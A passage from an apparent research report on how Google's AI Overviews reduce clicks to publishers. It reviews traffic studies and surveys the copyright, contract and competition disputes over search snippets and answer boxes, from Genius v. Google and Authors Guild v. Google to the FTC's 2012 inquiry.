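| None | 0 | 150 | 150 | – |
| 18% (Pew, March 2025) | 14.4 | 123 | 137.4 | 8.4% |
| 42% (Agarwal and Sen, April 2026 draft) | 33.6 | 87 | 120.6 | 19.6% |

The total loss more than doubles between the low share and the high one, although the overviews are no more effective at keeping readers on Google. Agarwal and Sen's own data show a loss similar to the one for the higher share. Across all searches, people who saw overviews as usual made 0.52 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.64 for people who never saw them, so the overviews reduced clicks to websites by about 19%.

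An estimate for a particular publisher should use the share of searches leading to its own pages that show AI overviews. For Penske Media, a share of about a fifth would imply a loss of roughly 9% of its search visits, much less than its drop of over a third in affiliate revenue. The two measures aren't equivalent, since readers looking for product reviews may see more overviews than readers of celebrity news. But the difference is large enough that a court would want to know what else happened to Penske's affiliate business. A news site that depends on breaking stories might have lost an even smaller share of its visits, because Google often doesn't show overviews for breaking news searches.

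### What publishers' own figures can show

Many publishers have reported a fall in visitors from Google. Digital Content Next, a US trade association for publishers, surveyed its members about their referral traffic from Google Search over eight weeks in May and June 2025. Nineteen companies replied, 12 of them news companies. Digiday reported that their median traffic was 10% lower than a year earlier, with a fall of 7% for news companies and 14% for the others. The association's chief executive, Jason Kint, called the losses a direct consequence of AI Overviews.

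Later figures are worse. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026* cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google Search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. In November 2026 the publisher Ziff Davis, whose sites include CNET and IGN, reported that its unpaid Google referrals had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

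These figures measure actual visits to publishers' own sites, which is what publishers care about. But they compare one period with another, so they also include the effects of anything else that changed in between.

Google's ranking updates are one such change. PPC Land noted that established medical sites lost much of their search visibility after a large update in December 2025. Health is also among the subjects where AI Overviews take the most clicks from publishers, so a health publisher that lost visitors that winter might blame either the update or AI Overviews. Its analytics would show fewer visits from Google in both cases.

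People have also moved some of their questions to chatbots. Chegg blamed ChatGPT for slower growth before it blamed AI Overviews for lost visits. A student who takes a chemistry problem to ChatGPT doesn't reach Google's results page, so Chegg loses the visit whether or not Google shows an AI Overview. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which questions on Stack Overflow, a programming help site, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, well before AI Overviews existed. They also cite an estimate that people who adopt chatbots make roughly 20% fewer searches. Chegg's claim about AI Overviews may still be right, since both products could have taken students from it, but its traffic figures alone don't show how much of the loss each caused.

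Publishers' traffic also depends on what is in the news. Define Media Group found that clicks from ordinary search results had fallen by 42% since Google expanded AI Overviews in May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Search Clicks Show Major Decrease As Traffic For Top Stories Grows*. It also found that publishers' breaking-news traffic grew by 103% between November 2024 and early 2026. International conflicts had led readers to search for news, and those searches often show a block of news links instead of an overview. A publisher with a strong newsroom could therefore gain traffic overall while its guides and reference articles lose most of their search readers.

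### Click rates by keyword

Companies that advise websites on search have more data than anyone else outside Google, but they usually cannot see what individual users do. They compare how often people click a result across a large set of search terms, either between terms with and without an AI overview or before and after Google introduced overviews.

In April 2025, Ahrefs, which sells search-analysis software, estimated from 300,000 keywords that an AI Overview reduced clicks on the top-ranking page by 34.5%. PPC Land reported that the estimate had risen to 58% by February 2026. Both estimates cover only the top-ranking page, which the randomised experiment found to be the hardest hit, so they overstate the loss across all results.

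Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, followed 42 client organisations from June 2024 to September 2025. The rate at which people clicked unpaid results fell by 61% on queries with an overview. A later article in PPC Land noted that it also fell by 41% on queries without one, so something other than an overview on the page was evidently reducing clicks. If the 41% fall is a fair measure of that background decline, the rate on overview queries would have dropped to 59% of its old level anyway. It actually dropped to 39%, so the overviews would account for a further fall of about a third, which is close to the experimental estimate and well below 61%.

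Seer also found that brands cited in an overview received 35% more unpaid clicks than brands left out. This may be because well-known brands are more likely to get both citations and clicks, rather than because citations bring visitors.

Losses of clicks vary widely by subject. SISTRIX, a German search-analytics company, estimated in March 2026 that AI Overviews had cut the click rate of the first result in Germany from 27% to 11%. It put the loss at 265 million clicks a month. Losses for whole industries ranged from 1% to just over 24%, and some specialist health sites lost more than 30%.

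Individual sites differ even more. Rijo (2026), in *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400*, describes five French sites that search consultant Glenn Gabe examined that autumn. The site in the headline lost nearly half its clicks and another's clicks fell from about 80 a day to 25, but two sites held steady. With so few sites, the comparison mostly shows that a national average would poorly predict any one publisher's loss.

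### Google's claim that clicks are stable

In August 2025, Elizabeth Reid said that total clicks were stable and that their quality had risen. Her claim about total clicks looks hard to reconcile with the results above. Radsch, who works at the Open Markets Institute, a group critical of large technology companies, objects that Google provided no evidence or independent audit.

The claim about volume could still be true if people search more while clicking less per search. If clicks per search fell by a fifth, a 25% increase in searches would keep total clicks the same. Google says AI Overviews do encourage people to search more.

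Agarwal and Sen found no sign that the overviews led people to search more. Their participants made about 98 searches each over two weeks, and hiding the overviews made no statistically detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the overviews' effect was wide, from about 12 fewer searches per person to 22 more. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Google on this point, and two weeks is too short to see people form new habits. However, any extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. On the kinds of search that produce overviews, people who saw them made about 16 clicks to outside sites over the two weeks, compared with between 23 and 24 for people who didn't.

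Google's Reid also argues that the clicks lost to AI Overviews are the shallow ones, from people who would have taken one fact from a page and left. If so, hiding the overviews should bring those visits back and shorten the average visit. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often visitors pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. The recovered visits therefore looked much like the others. This is the best available evidence against Google's claim, though time on a page is an imperfect measure of a visitor's value. Google could respond with figures on purchases or subscriptions.

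Participants also rated their searches no better with overviews than without them. Google might reply that people rarely notice small time savings, and more than 95% of the participants in the two main groups either noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure.

### Older evidence on snippets

Long before AI Overviews, researchers studied how answers and extracts in search results affected clicks, and they found both gains and losses. Chapekis and colleagues cite several studies, going back to 2010, in which summaries and similar features could reduce click rates. A 2017 Ahrefs comparison found that the featured snippet received about 8.6% of clicks and the first ordinary result below it about 19.6%, while a first result with no snippet above it received about 26%. A page that Google moved from fifth place into the snippet could therefore gain visitors, but the page in first place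 lost some.

Short extracts in ordinary listings help publishers. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) cites a test, published by Google in 2019, in which removing most of the detail from news listings cut publishers' traffic by 45%. Google released that result while campaigning against the EU's copyright directive, so it had a reason to publicise a large number, but independent research on news aggregators is mostly consistent with it. Zhang and colleagues describe a study of a period when Google News carried no Associated Press articles. The study concluded that the service's extracts had increased visits to publishers overall. When Google News closed in Spain in 2014, total news reading fell by about 20%.

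An extract of a line or two helps readers decide whether to open an article, and they often still have to open it to learn what happened. An AI Overview is more likely to give them the information they wanted. Google can fairly cite the older research against publishers who say that any display of their text reduces their readership, but it can't assume that a full answer has the same effect as a headline and a sentence. Wikipedia lost search visits even though AI Overviews cite it more than almost any other site.

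### What a court would need

Until recently, courts had little of this evidence. When Judge Mehta refused to order an opt-out, he wrote that he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher." A study of the average website would now help a court, but it couldn't establish what a particular plaintiff lost.

In a US antitrust case, a publisher must prove that the unlawful conduct caused it some real loss. Once it has, courts accept a reasonable estimate of the amount, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946). The publisher, not Google, must separate the losses caused by that conduct from those caused by ranking updates, chatbots and lawful competition.

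Google's logs would be the best evidence. For each query that returned a link to the plaintiff's site, they should show whether an overview appeared, where it was on the page, and what the user clicked. Google also tests changes to search on random groups of users, so it may already have compared the same queries with and without overviews. A plaintiff could seek those records in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, but only if its case survives a motion to dismiss.

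Publishers can now get some data without suing. In June 2026, the CMA decided that Google must give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features. According to a CMA summary from August, these figures include clicks and click rates, but they combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. They also don't measure how many visits the AI features prevented.

*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of Google's AI features. The site estimated that the features had supplied 21% of its Google clicks, and clicks on its ordinary listings may have increased after it left. The estimate measures what the site gained from being in the AI overviews, but it is little help in measuring the harm they did, because the overviews still appear above the site's links after it opts out.

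The same difficulty affects any calculation of damages. Because Penske objects only to how Google obtains its content, the court would have to compare Penske's actual traffic with what it would have received if Google had needed permission. Google might still have shown overviews using material from publishers who agreed or whom it paid, and many readers still wouldn't have clicked. Agarwal and Sen's 40% figure is based on a comparison with no overviews, so it would probably overstate the loss on this theory. Penske could avoid part of the problem by claiming the licence fee Google should have paid, which would require evidence of prices more than of clicks. In a copyright case, lost visits matter mainly as evidence that the answers harm the market for the articles.

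Finally, the publisher has to estimate how much money the lost visits were worth. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan illustrate this with typical advertising rates of about $9 to $31 per thousand page views. At those rates, a site that lost 100 million visits a month, as they estimate Wikipedia did, would lose $0.9 million to $3.1 million in monthly advertising revenue. A real plaintiff would use its own accounts and would want to add the subscriptions and affiliate sales that the lost readers might have brought. Those are harder to estimate because most visitors from search never buy anything and a few are worth a great deal.

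## How copyright and contract suits over snippets and answer boxes ended

US courts have generally let search engines copy other people's work when the copies helped users find the originals, but they ruled against services whose copies let customers skip the originals. None of these older cases involved text written by a model. The case closest to AI answers, Genius v. Google, concerned an answer box that showed complete song lyrics. Google won on grounds unrelated to whether the box took visitors from Genius.

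### The lyrics box and the watermark

Genius is a website where music fans transcribe lyrics. Songwriters and music publishers usually own the lyrics but rarely keep a written catalogue, so somebody has to listen to each recording and type them out. Genius Media Group (2019) described this work in its complaint against Google and LyricFind, a Canadian company that supplies lyrics to other businesses. Genius had licences from the music publishers to display the lyrics, and it earned money from advertising and from licensing its transcriptions to companies such as Apple.

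Google added lyrics boxes to its search results around December 2014. A box could show a song's full lyrics above the ordinary results, and on most phones it filled the screen. Genius noticed that some boxes matched its transcriptions down to the punctuation and line breaks, a match that two people transcribing separately would be unlikely to produce.

In August 2016 Genius began marking the lyrics of selected songs to detect copying. It made the 2nd, 5th, 13th, 14th, 16th and 20th apostrophes in each song curly and left the rest straight. If the straight ones are dots and the curly ones dashes, the sequence spells "REDHANDED" in Morse code. Few readers would notice the pattern, and nobody transcribing the song independently would reproduce it.

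Between October and December 2018, Genius put the apostrophe pattern into 301 new songs. Google showed a lyrics box for 271 of them, and 116 of those boxes, or 43%, contained the pattern. Google replied that it got its lyrics from licensed suppliers, not by scraping websites. It traced the examples to LyricFind, whose chief executive denied taking lyrics from Genius. The pattern disappeared from the boxes soon after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dispute in June 2019. Genius then hid a second pattern in the spaces between words. Some songs with both patterns appeared on Google with only the second, so a person or program had removed the first.

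Genius also had unusually clear traffic figures. When Selena Gomez released "Lose You To Love Me" in October 2019, Genius was the first result for a search for its lyrics, and about 75% of people who made that search clicked through to Genius. Google added an answer box on November 3, and the next day the rate was 5%.

No court tested these allegations, because the case ended before any evidence was heard. The traffic figures also measure the effect of the box rather than the effect of the copying. If LyricFind had transcribed the lyrics itself, the box would have taken the same clicks. Penske's claim for damages has the same weakness.

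Publishers would find it hard to repeat the experiment with AI answers. The watermark worked because someone had copied the lyrics character by character, and a model that rewrites a passage would probably remove the pattern.

### Why the contract claim failed

Genius could not sue for copyright infringement because it did not own the lyrics. It relied instead on its terms of service, which were linked at the bottom of every page. According to those terms, anyone who used the site, registered or not, agreed not to copy its content for commercial purposes. Genius sued in a New York state court for breach of contract, unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

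Google and LyricFind moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were copyright claims under other names. Federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect the same thing, a rule called preemption. Judge Margo Brodie of the Eastern District of New York agreed and dismissed the suit in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2020). The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, applied a two-part test and upheld her decision in March 2022 under the same case name.

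First, the courts considered whether the claim concerned a kind of work that copyright covers. It did, because song lyrics are literary works. Genius argued that copyright law could not displace its claim because its transcriptions were too unoriginal for copyright to protect. The Second Circuit held that the lack of originality made no difference. Congress left some works free for anyone to copy, and states may not protect them under another law. Otherwise, a state could give the telephone company in *Feist* control over listings that the Supreme Court had said others could copy.

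Genius also argued that it wanted to protect its investment in making transcriptions, rather than the transcriptions themselves. The judges rejected this argument because Genius had repeatedly alleged in its complaint that the defendants took "content".

The second part of the test was whether Genius was claiming a right equivalent to one that copyright already grants. A copyright owner controls who may reproduce, adapt, distribute or publicly display a work, and Genius's terms forbade much the same acts. A state-law claim escapes preemption only if it has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Genius pointed out that a contract requires both sides to agree and to exchange something of value, and that it binds only the people who made it. The court decided that Genius was still trying to control copying, despite these features.

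Unlike a contract negotiated between two companies, terms that bind everyone who opens a web page cover nearly everyone who could copy it, so in practice they work much like a copyright. Genius would have had a better case if Google had promised to pay it for each transcription. The same appeals court had allowed a contract claim in 2012 because the claim rested on a promise to pay.

The unfair competition claim failed for similar reasons. Genius accused the defendants of bad faith and of hiding the evidence, but knowingly copying something is not a different kind of wrong from copying it. The alleged concealment also came after the copying, and LyricFind had allegedly taken the lyrics from a public website, so it did not need to trick anyone.

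Genius's last argument relied on an exception for "hot news", which dates from a 1918 dispute between two news agencies. It protects time-sensitive information that one company gathers at a cost and a direct competitor takes without paying, if doing so would threaten the supply of that information. The court had previously rejected a claim over information that the defendant republished at least ten days later, and Genius's example involved a gap of eleven days.

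The judges issued the decision as a summary order, which does not bind later courts, and restricted it to "the specific facts Genius pleaded". Other appeals courts have been more willing to enforce contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a software licence against a man who had bought telephone listings on a CD and put them online, even though the listings could not be copyrighted.

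Genius asked the Supreme Court to decide whether businesses may use contracts to stop people copying their content. The court asked the US government for its view, and the government advised against taking the case. The justices declined to hear it on June 26, 2023, according to SCOTUSblog's *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC*. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Rejects Lawsuit Accusing Google of Stealing Millions of Song Lyrics* (2023) reports that this left the lower court's ruling in place. Declining a case does not mean the justices agreed with the ruling, so the disagreement among the appeals courts remains.

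### What changes when a publisher owns its articles

A newspaper normally owns the articles its staff write, so it can sue for copyright infringement without relying on its terms of service. Preemption would not bar that suit, because it displaces only state-law claims. A court would have to decide whether the AI answer copied protected wording and, if so, whether the copying was fair use. The Genius courts did not have to consider either question.

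Owning the copyright in an article does not help a publisher much if an AI answer takes only the article's facts. Suppose a newspaper spends six months finding out that a hospital hid its death rates, and an AI Overview reports the finding in new words. The overview itself might not infringe the newspaper's copyright, because copyright does not protect facts. If the newspaper sued under its terms of service or unfair competition law instead, a court that followed the Second Circuit would probably hold those claims preempted, as Genius's were, because an article is a kind of work that copyright covers.

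The hot news exception fits fresh reporting better than song lyrics, but courts apply it narrowly. In *Barclays v. Theflyonthewall.com* (2011), the Second Circuit rejected investment banks' claim against a financial news site that published their stock recommendations before the banks wanted them public. The court reasoned that the site was reporting news and attributing each recommendation to the bank that made it. Google could make a similar argument about overviews that link to their sources. The exception would matter most for breaking news, where overviews often don't appear.

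Many publishers own only some of what they publish. A local paper may print agency stories and freelancers' photographs under licence, and a discussion forum may let its users keep the copyright in their posts. A publisher without exclusive rights to that material is in much the same position as Genius and would need another legal basis for its claim.

### Thumbnails and book snippets

Most of the other US cases depended on fair use. A court considers four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Under the first factor, judges give weight to whether a use is "transformative", meaning it adds something with a new purpose or character instead of merely replacing the original.

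The first important search case was the Ninth Circuit's *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003). Arriba ran a search engine that displayed results as small pictures, called thumbnails. In January 1999 its crawler copied 35 photographs of the American West by Leslie Kelly, a professional photographer, without his permission. Arriba made a low-resolution thumbnail of each and deleted the full-size copy.

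The appeals court, which covers California and other western states, held that the thumbnails were fair use. Kelly's photographs were meant to give people an aesthetic experience, while Arriba's thumbnails helped people find pictures. Arriba had copied whole photographs, but users would have struggled to recognise them from a fragment. The thumbnails also did not harm Kelly's market. The court said they would "guide users to Kelly's web site rather than away from it", because anyone who wanted a good picture still had to go there.

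Arriba also displayed Kelly's full-size photographs within its own pages by loading them from the sites that stored them. In 2002, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Arriba on this point, reasoning that people who could see the full picture on Arriba's site no longer needed to visit Kelly's. It withdrew that opinion in 2003 on procedural grounds and sent the question back to the lower court. The case therefore allows thumbnails but leaves open whether a search engine may show the full-size picture.

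Google won a similar case, the Ninth Circuit's *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon* (2007), on facts less favorable to it. Perfect 10 sold subscriptions to photographs of nude models. Other websites had copied the photographs without permission, and Google Image Search showed thumbnails of those copies. Perfect 10 had also licensed another company to sell small versions for mobile phones, so Google's free thumbnails could replace a product people paid for. The trial judge had considered this important enough to block the thumbnails while the case continued.

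The appeals court reversed that decision. It said a search engine turns a picture into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information", and gave this new purpose more weight than the possible loss of phone sales. The trial judge had not found that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone. The U.S. Copyright Office summarises the appeals court's view of the market harm as "hypothetical". Publishers now have a randomised experiment and their own traffic records, so a court would find it harder to dismiss their losses as hypothetical.

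Google also avoided liability for displaying the full-size pictures, because it did not store them. It sent the user's browser the address of the website that stored them, and that site supplied the pictures. This argument would not help Google with AI Overviews, because it generates and delivers their text itself.

*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) extended the reasoning to text. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books, many still in copyright, and let people search them. Search results listed the books that contained a phrase and showed up to three snippets from each, usually about three lines long. Authors sued in 2005, and a judge rejected a proposed $125 million settlement in 2011.

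The Second Circuit accepted both the scanning and the snippets as fair use. Google had designed the display so that nobody could piece a book together from it. Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one entire page in ten, and repeating a search brought up the same snippets. The plaintiffs' researchers spent weeks trying to extract as much text as they could and never got more than 16% of a book, in scattered fragments. Google showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks, because a few lines could satisfy the reader.

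The court accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets. Its example was a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds the year in a snippet from a biography, and never buys or borrows the book. The court held that this loss generally did not count against Google, since the student had taken a fact that the biographer did not own. This is the most troublesome passage for publishers in any of these cases, because many of the visits they lose to AI Overviews would have come from people looking for a fact.

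But the ruling also depended on how little Google showed. An AI Overview is meant to answer the searcher's question, and Google's reason for leaving cookbooks out of its book snippets would apply to many of the recipes and guides that AI Overviews summarise.

### Excerpts and clips that replaced the original

Meltwater, a Norwegian company, sold a news-monitoring service to businesses and government agencies for thousands of dollars a year. Its crawlers scanned about 162,000 news sites, and subscribers received daily reports of articles containing keywords they chose. Each entry had the headline, a link, up to 300 characters from the article's opening and usually about 140 more characters around the keyword. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that American newspapers own together, sued Meltwater over its use of 33 articles.

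In *Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc* (2013), Judge Denise Cote of the Southern District of New York rejected Meltwater's fair use defence without a trial. She assumed that search engines make transformative use of what they copy, but did not accept that Meltwater did. Information Today summarised her view as being that Meltwater was "repackaging" material rather than transforming it. The law firm Skadden (2014) distinguished Meltwater from search engines because its customers used the service to read the news rather than to find it.

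Meltwater's excerpts were short, but so were many of the articles. The shortest of the 33 articles had 75 words in four sentences, and Meltwater sent out nearly all of the first two. Its reports reproduced between about 4.5% and 61% of an article. AP's writers also put the most important information in the opening lines, so those lines alone gave readers the main points of the story. By contrast, a thumbnail of one of Kelly's landscapes gave viewers much less of what the photographer was selling.

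Meltwater's own sales material weakened its case. One employee had suggested telling customers that an excerpt "saves you time so you don't have to read the full article." AP also licensed excerpts to three of Meltwater's competitors, so Meltwater was getting for free what they paid for.

Subscribers clicked through to the articles about 0.08% of the time. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, put the rate for Google News at about 56%. Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights* (2013) objected that the rate might be low only because Meltwater was bad at finding relevant articles, or because AP's articles were not very interesting. That criticism is fair if the rate is considered alone. A company that only wants to know whether a newspaper has mentioned it may never have intended to read the article, so AP may not have lost a reader to the excerpt.

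The same objection applies to Pew's low figure for clicks on the sources that AI Overviews cite. The randomised experiment is better evidence that overviews replace visits.

The defendant in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the broadcasts searchable by the words spoken. For $500 a month, a subscriber could search for a phrase and watch clips of up to ten minutes. On appeal, Fox challenged the clips and the features that let subscribers save and share them, but not the search function.

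The Second Circuit held that TVEyes's service had a somewhat transformative purpose, because it let people find and watch the footage they needed in a huge body of material, but TVEyes still lost. News segments are short, so a ten-minute clip would usually give the subscriber everything Fox had broadcast on the subject. The service's success also showed that people would pay to watch clips this way, and TVEyes had deprived Fox of that revenue.

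The TVEyes ruling is the most useful of the fair use precedents for publishers. TVEyes had built an efficient research tool but still needed permission for what it showed. An AI company could likewise have a good defence for copying pages into a search index but a weaker one for the answers it shows.

### The test these cases share

In each of these cases, the judges cared about what users could do with the display. A blurred thumbnail or a few lines from a book helped people decide whether they wanted the original. Meltwater's excerpts and TVEyes's clips gave many customers enough that they did not need the original. Meltwater lost even though it linked to every article it excerpted.

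| Service | What the user saw | What the user still needed the original for |
|---|---|---|
| Arriba and Google Images | A small, low-resolution picture | A picture good enough to enjoy or use |
| Google Books | Up to three short snippets per search | Nearly everything except an isolated fact |
| Meltwater | The opening of the article and a matching sentence | The remaining detail, if any |
| TVEyes | Up to ten minutes of video | Very little on that subject |

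An AI Overview looks more like Meltwater's reports than like a thumbnail, because it often gives people the information they were searching for. But Meltwater copied AP's sentences word for word and conceded that copyright protected the text it copied, while an overview usually puts the facts in new words. These precedents therefore help publishers most when an answer closely follows an article's wording or structure, or when a court treats copying whole articles into the system as a use that needs its own justification.

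The market for licences could matter as much as the clicks. AP and Fox were both selling the kind of access that the defendants took. In the Google Books case, the authors had no right to charge for information about where a phrase appears in their books. Publishers can now point to dozens of licences with AI companies. Arguing from lost licence fees can be circular, since a publisher loses a fee only if the law required a licence. Courts therefore tend to count only licensing markets that already exist or that copyright owners would normally develop. The AI deals make it easier for publishers to show such a market than it was when Google launched AI Overviews.

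### Disputes that ended in deals

Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, sued Google in Washington in March 2005 over Google News, which displayed its headlines, photographs and opening sentences. AFP asked for at least $17.5 million. Google argued, among other things, that headlines were too short for copyright to protect. They settled in April 2007 with a licence and did not disclose its price, and Google News began hosting full articles from AFP and other agencies that August. No court decided whether displaying a headline and an opening sentence infringed AFP's copyright.

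In Belgium, Copiepresse, which represented French- and German-language newspapers, sued Google over the headlines and extracts in Google News and over Google's cache, its stored copies of web pages. The cache let people read articles for free after the papers had moved them into paid archives. A Brussels court ruled for Copiepresse in September 2006 and, after hearing Google's side, again in February 2007. An appeals court upheld the result in May 2011.

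Google had argued that the papers could have used technical controls to keep their pages out. The Belgian courts replied that copyright requires permission in advance, so owners don't have to object. A federal court in Nevada had taken the opposite view in *Field v. Google* (2006), another cache case also discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Search Engines*. The writer in that case knew how to tell Google not to store his pages but chose not to, and the judge treated his silence as permission. Germany's highest civil court reasoned similarly about image thumbnails in 2010. But in the Southern District of New York's Meltwater case, Judge Cote rejected the argument because it would have made publishers responsible for preventing copying.

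These rulings matter for AI because most publishers allowed Googlebot to crawl their sites before AI Overviews existed. Even a court that treats a publisher's failure to opt out as permission would have to decide what that permission covered. The writer in *Field* could have opted out of Google's cache and stayed in search results, but in May 2024 a publisher could not opt out of AI Overviews without also losing its ordinary search snippet.

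The Belgian papers won a copyright ruling that let them refuse Google's use of their content, but they still wanted visitors from its search results. In July 2011 Google removed them from its ordinary search results as well as from Google News, saying that the ruling required it. The papers accused Google of retaliation, and Google restored them within days, after they gave their permission. The two sides settled in December 2012. Google covered the papers' legal costs and agreed to advertise in them, and the papers agreed to use Google's advertising services. Google insisted that it was not paying for content.

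Getty Images, which licenses photographs, used competition law. In January 2013, Google began displaying large, high-resolution pictures in its image results. Getty complained to the European Commission in April 2016 that people who could see the full picture on Google had little reason to visit the source site, an issue that *Kelly* had left open.

In February 2018 Getty and Google announced a licensing partnership, and Getty withdrew its complaint. Days later Google removed the "View Image" button, which had opened a picture without the page around it, and kept the button that led to the website. Google said the change was meant to connect users with useful websites and acknowledged that the agreement with Getty was part of the reason. The settlement created no precedent, but it led to a change that none of the US rulings above had required, and the change applied to every photographer,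 including those who had never complained.

### Outcomes

| Dispute | Result | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Genius v. Google | Google and LyricFind won | Google began naming its lyrics supplier in 2019, after press coverage |
| Kelly v. Arriba Soft | Arriba won on thumbnails; the appeals court left full-size pictures undecided | Arriba removed Kelly's pictures and stopped crawling the sites that held them |
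| Perfect 10 v. Amazon | Google won on thumbnails at a preliminary stage | None required for thumbnails |
| Authors Guild v. Google | Google won | None required |
| Associated Press v. Meltwater | AP won in the trial court; the companies settled in July 2013 | The companies agreed to develop products together |
| Fox News v. TVEyes | Fox won on appeal | The court ordered a revised injunction against TVEyes |
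| AFP v. Google | Settled with a licence | Google News hosted AFP's articles |
| Copiepresse v. Google | The newspapers won, then settled | Google removed their articles from Google News and its cache |
| Getty Images and Google | Getty withdrew its complaint after a licensing deal | Google removed the "View Image" button |

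## How competition complaints and payment laws over snippets ended

Some publishers and review sites took their complaints about snippets and answer boxes to competition authorities and legislatures instead of copyright courts. A right to opt out usually brought them no money, because sites that used it lost visitors. Google mostly paid after an authority or government forced it to negotiate or credibly threatened to. But compulsion did not always lead to payment. In Spain, Google closed its news service rather than pay, and in Canada, Google paid but Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news.

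### Copied reviews and the FTC's inquiry

Yelp, which publishes users' reviews of restaurants and other local businesses, once licensed its reviews to Google. In 2009 Google launched a competing service, Google Places, with too few reviews of its own. In *Yelp Inc. v. Google LLC*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Yelp alleges that Google then failed to agree a new licence or buy the company, and began copying its reviews. TripAdvisor, which collects reviews of hotels and restaurants, complained of the same treatment.

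Either site could have blocked Google's crawler, but the site would then have dropped out of Google's search results. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department, opened an inquiry into Google in 2011. Its staff found that when the two companies objected to the copying, Google threatened to remove them from its search results, and the companies backed down.

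In an August 2012 memo, the staff wrote that the copying "should be condemned as a conditional refusal to deal", meaning that Google would list a site only if the site let Google use its content elsewhere. They also found that Google had offered no efficiency justification. The other main allegation was that Google ranked its own services above competitors' sites. The staff called that decision close but advised against suing, because the changes to its results at least partly helped users.

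Penske Media now makes much the same argument about AI Overviews. But the FTC's five commissioners did not follow the memo's advice. On January 3, 2013, they voted unanimously to close the search inquiry. Skadden's *FTC Ends Google Investigation With a ‘Slap on the Wrist’* (2013) reports that three of them had "strong concerns" about the copying but that the commission disagreed over whether the law covered it. Rosch (2013), one of the other two commissioners, wrote that the copying did not violate the antitrust laws "in any respect".

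The FTC usually settles such matters with a consent order, which carries fines for each violation, but this time it accepted a letter from Google. Google promised to put up a web form within 90 days that sites could use to keep their content out of its specialised pages. The FTC said that sites using the form would still appear in ordinary search results. Yelp and TripAdvisor had previously been unable to keep their content out of those pages without also leaving ordinary search results.

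However, the promise covered only Google's shopping, local, flights, hotels and Advisor pages, their successors, and any specialised pages that Google launched in the next three years. It applied only in the United States and only to whole domains, so a site could not withhold its reviews but leave in its photographs. It did not cover the main results page, where Google was already putting answers. Google's *The Federal Trade Commission closes its antitrust review* gave the weather in San Francisco and Tom Hanks's films as examples of queries the company now answered directly. Featured snippets arrived a year later, and the form offered no way to refuse them.

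FairSearch, a group of Google's critics that included TripAdvisor and Microsoft, called the outcome "disappointing and premature" (SiliconANGLE, 2013). Oren Etzioni, who ran a shopping-advice site, told ITPro that the concessions were "real, but not game changers". The commissioners also disagreed about whether the letter could be enforced. The chairman, Jon Leibowitz, expected Google to keep its word and mentioned financial penalties if it did not. Rosch replied that without a consent decree Google could resume the practices at any time without penalty, and said the commission had promised an elephant and produced "a couple of mice".

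In September 2017, Yelp told the FTC that Google was again using its photographs. Yelp had searched for 150 businesses and said that Google showed a Yelp photograph as the main image for 110 of them. Google's 2012 commitments to the FTC were due to expire that December. Five days before they did, Google told the agency in *2012 Voluntary Commitments* (Lawrence, 2017) that it would keep the opt-out as its own policy. Proskauer's *Google Extends Commitments with the FTC over Crawling of Third Party Content* (2018) describes this as an extension, but Google can now end the policy without breaking a commitment.

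In May 2012, the European Commission raised competition concerns with Google, including that it copied rivals' content, such as reviews. The Commission first fined Google in 2017, imposing €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. It never ruled on the copying concern.

### Celebrity fortunes in an answer box

The FTC's opt-out would not have helped Brian Warner, who runs CelebrityNetWorth, a site that estimates how rich famous people are. Warner told his story in The Outline's *How Google eats a business whole* (2017), and then in a written statement for a congressional hearing on July 16, 2019. The House Judiciary Committee's *Online Platforms and Market Power, Part 2* (2020) lists his statement and one from Genius.

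In 2014 a Google employee asked Warner for his data to use in the Knowledge Graph, offering a link but no payment. Warner refused, because most of his visitors wanted a single number and would have no reason to click once they had it. In February 2016 Google began showing featured snippets for all 25,000 people in his database anyway. He had added a few friends who were not celebrities, with made-up net worths, and Google displayed those too.

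Warner said that traffic in January 2017 was 65% lower than a year earlier, and that he had laid off half his staff, which had peaked at 12. The comparison is his own, and other changes during the year may have contributed to the drop. But some visitors returned when Google later stopped showing snippets for less famous people, which suggests that the snippets caused a good part of the loss.

Google could still copy from Warner's public pages after he refused by email. To keep them out of featured snippets, he would have had to use `nosnippet`, which would also have removed his ordinary extracts. Some of the boxes did not credit him, because Google took the number from another site that had cited him. Congress passed no law on answer boxes after the hearing.

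In October 2025, Warner set a trap for Google's AI answers. He changed the net worths of eight celebrities in an article to numbers that spell "OVERVIEW" if A is 1 and B is 2, then backdated the article by ten years to bury it in his archive (Warner, 2025, *Operation OVERVIEW*). Unlike Genius's apostrophes, a number should survive when a model rewrites the surrounding text. The method works only for sites whose main product is figures, and they have to publish wrong ones for a while. Warner does not report a result in *Operation OVERVIEW*.

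### Yelp's lawsuit

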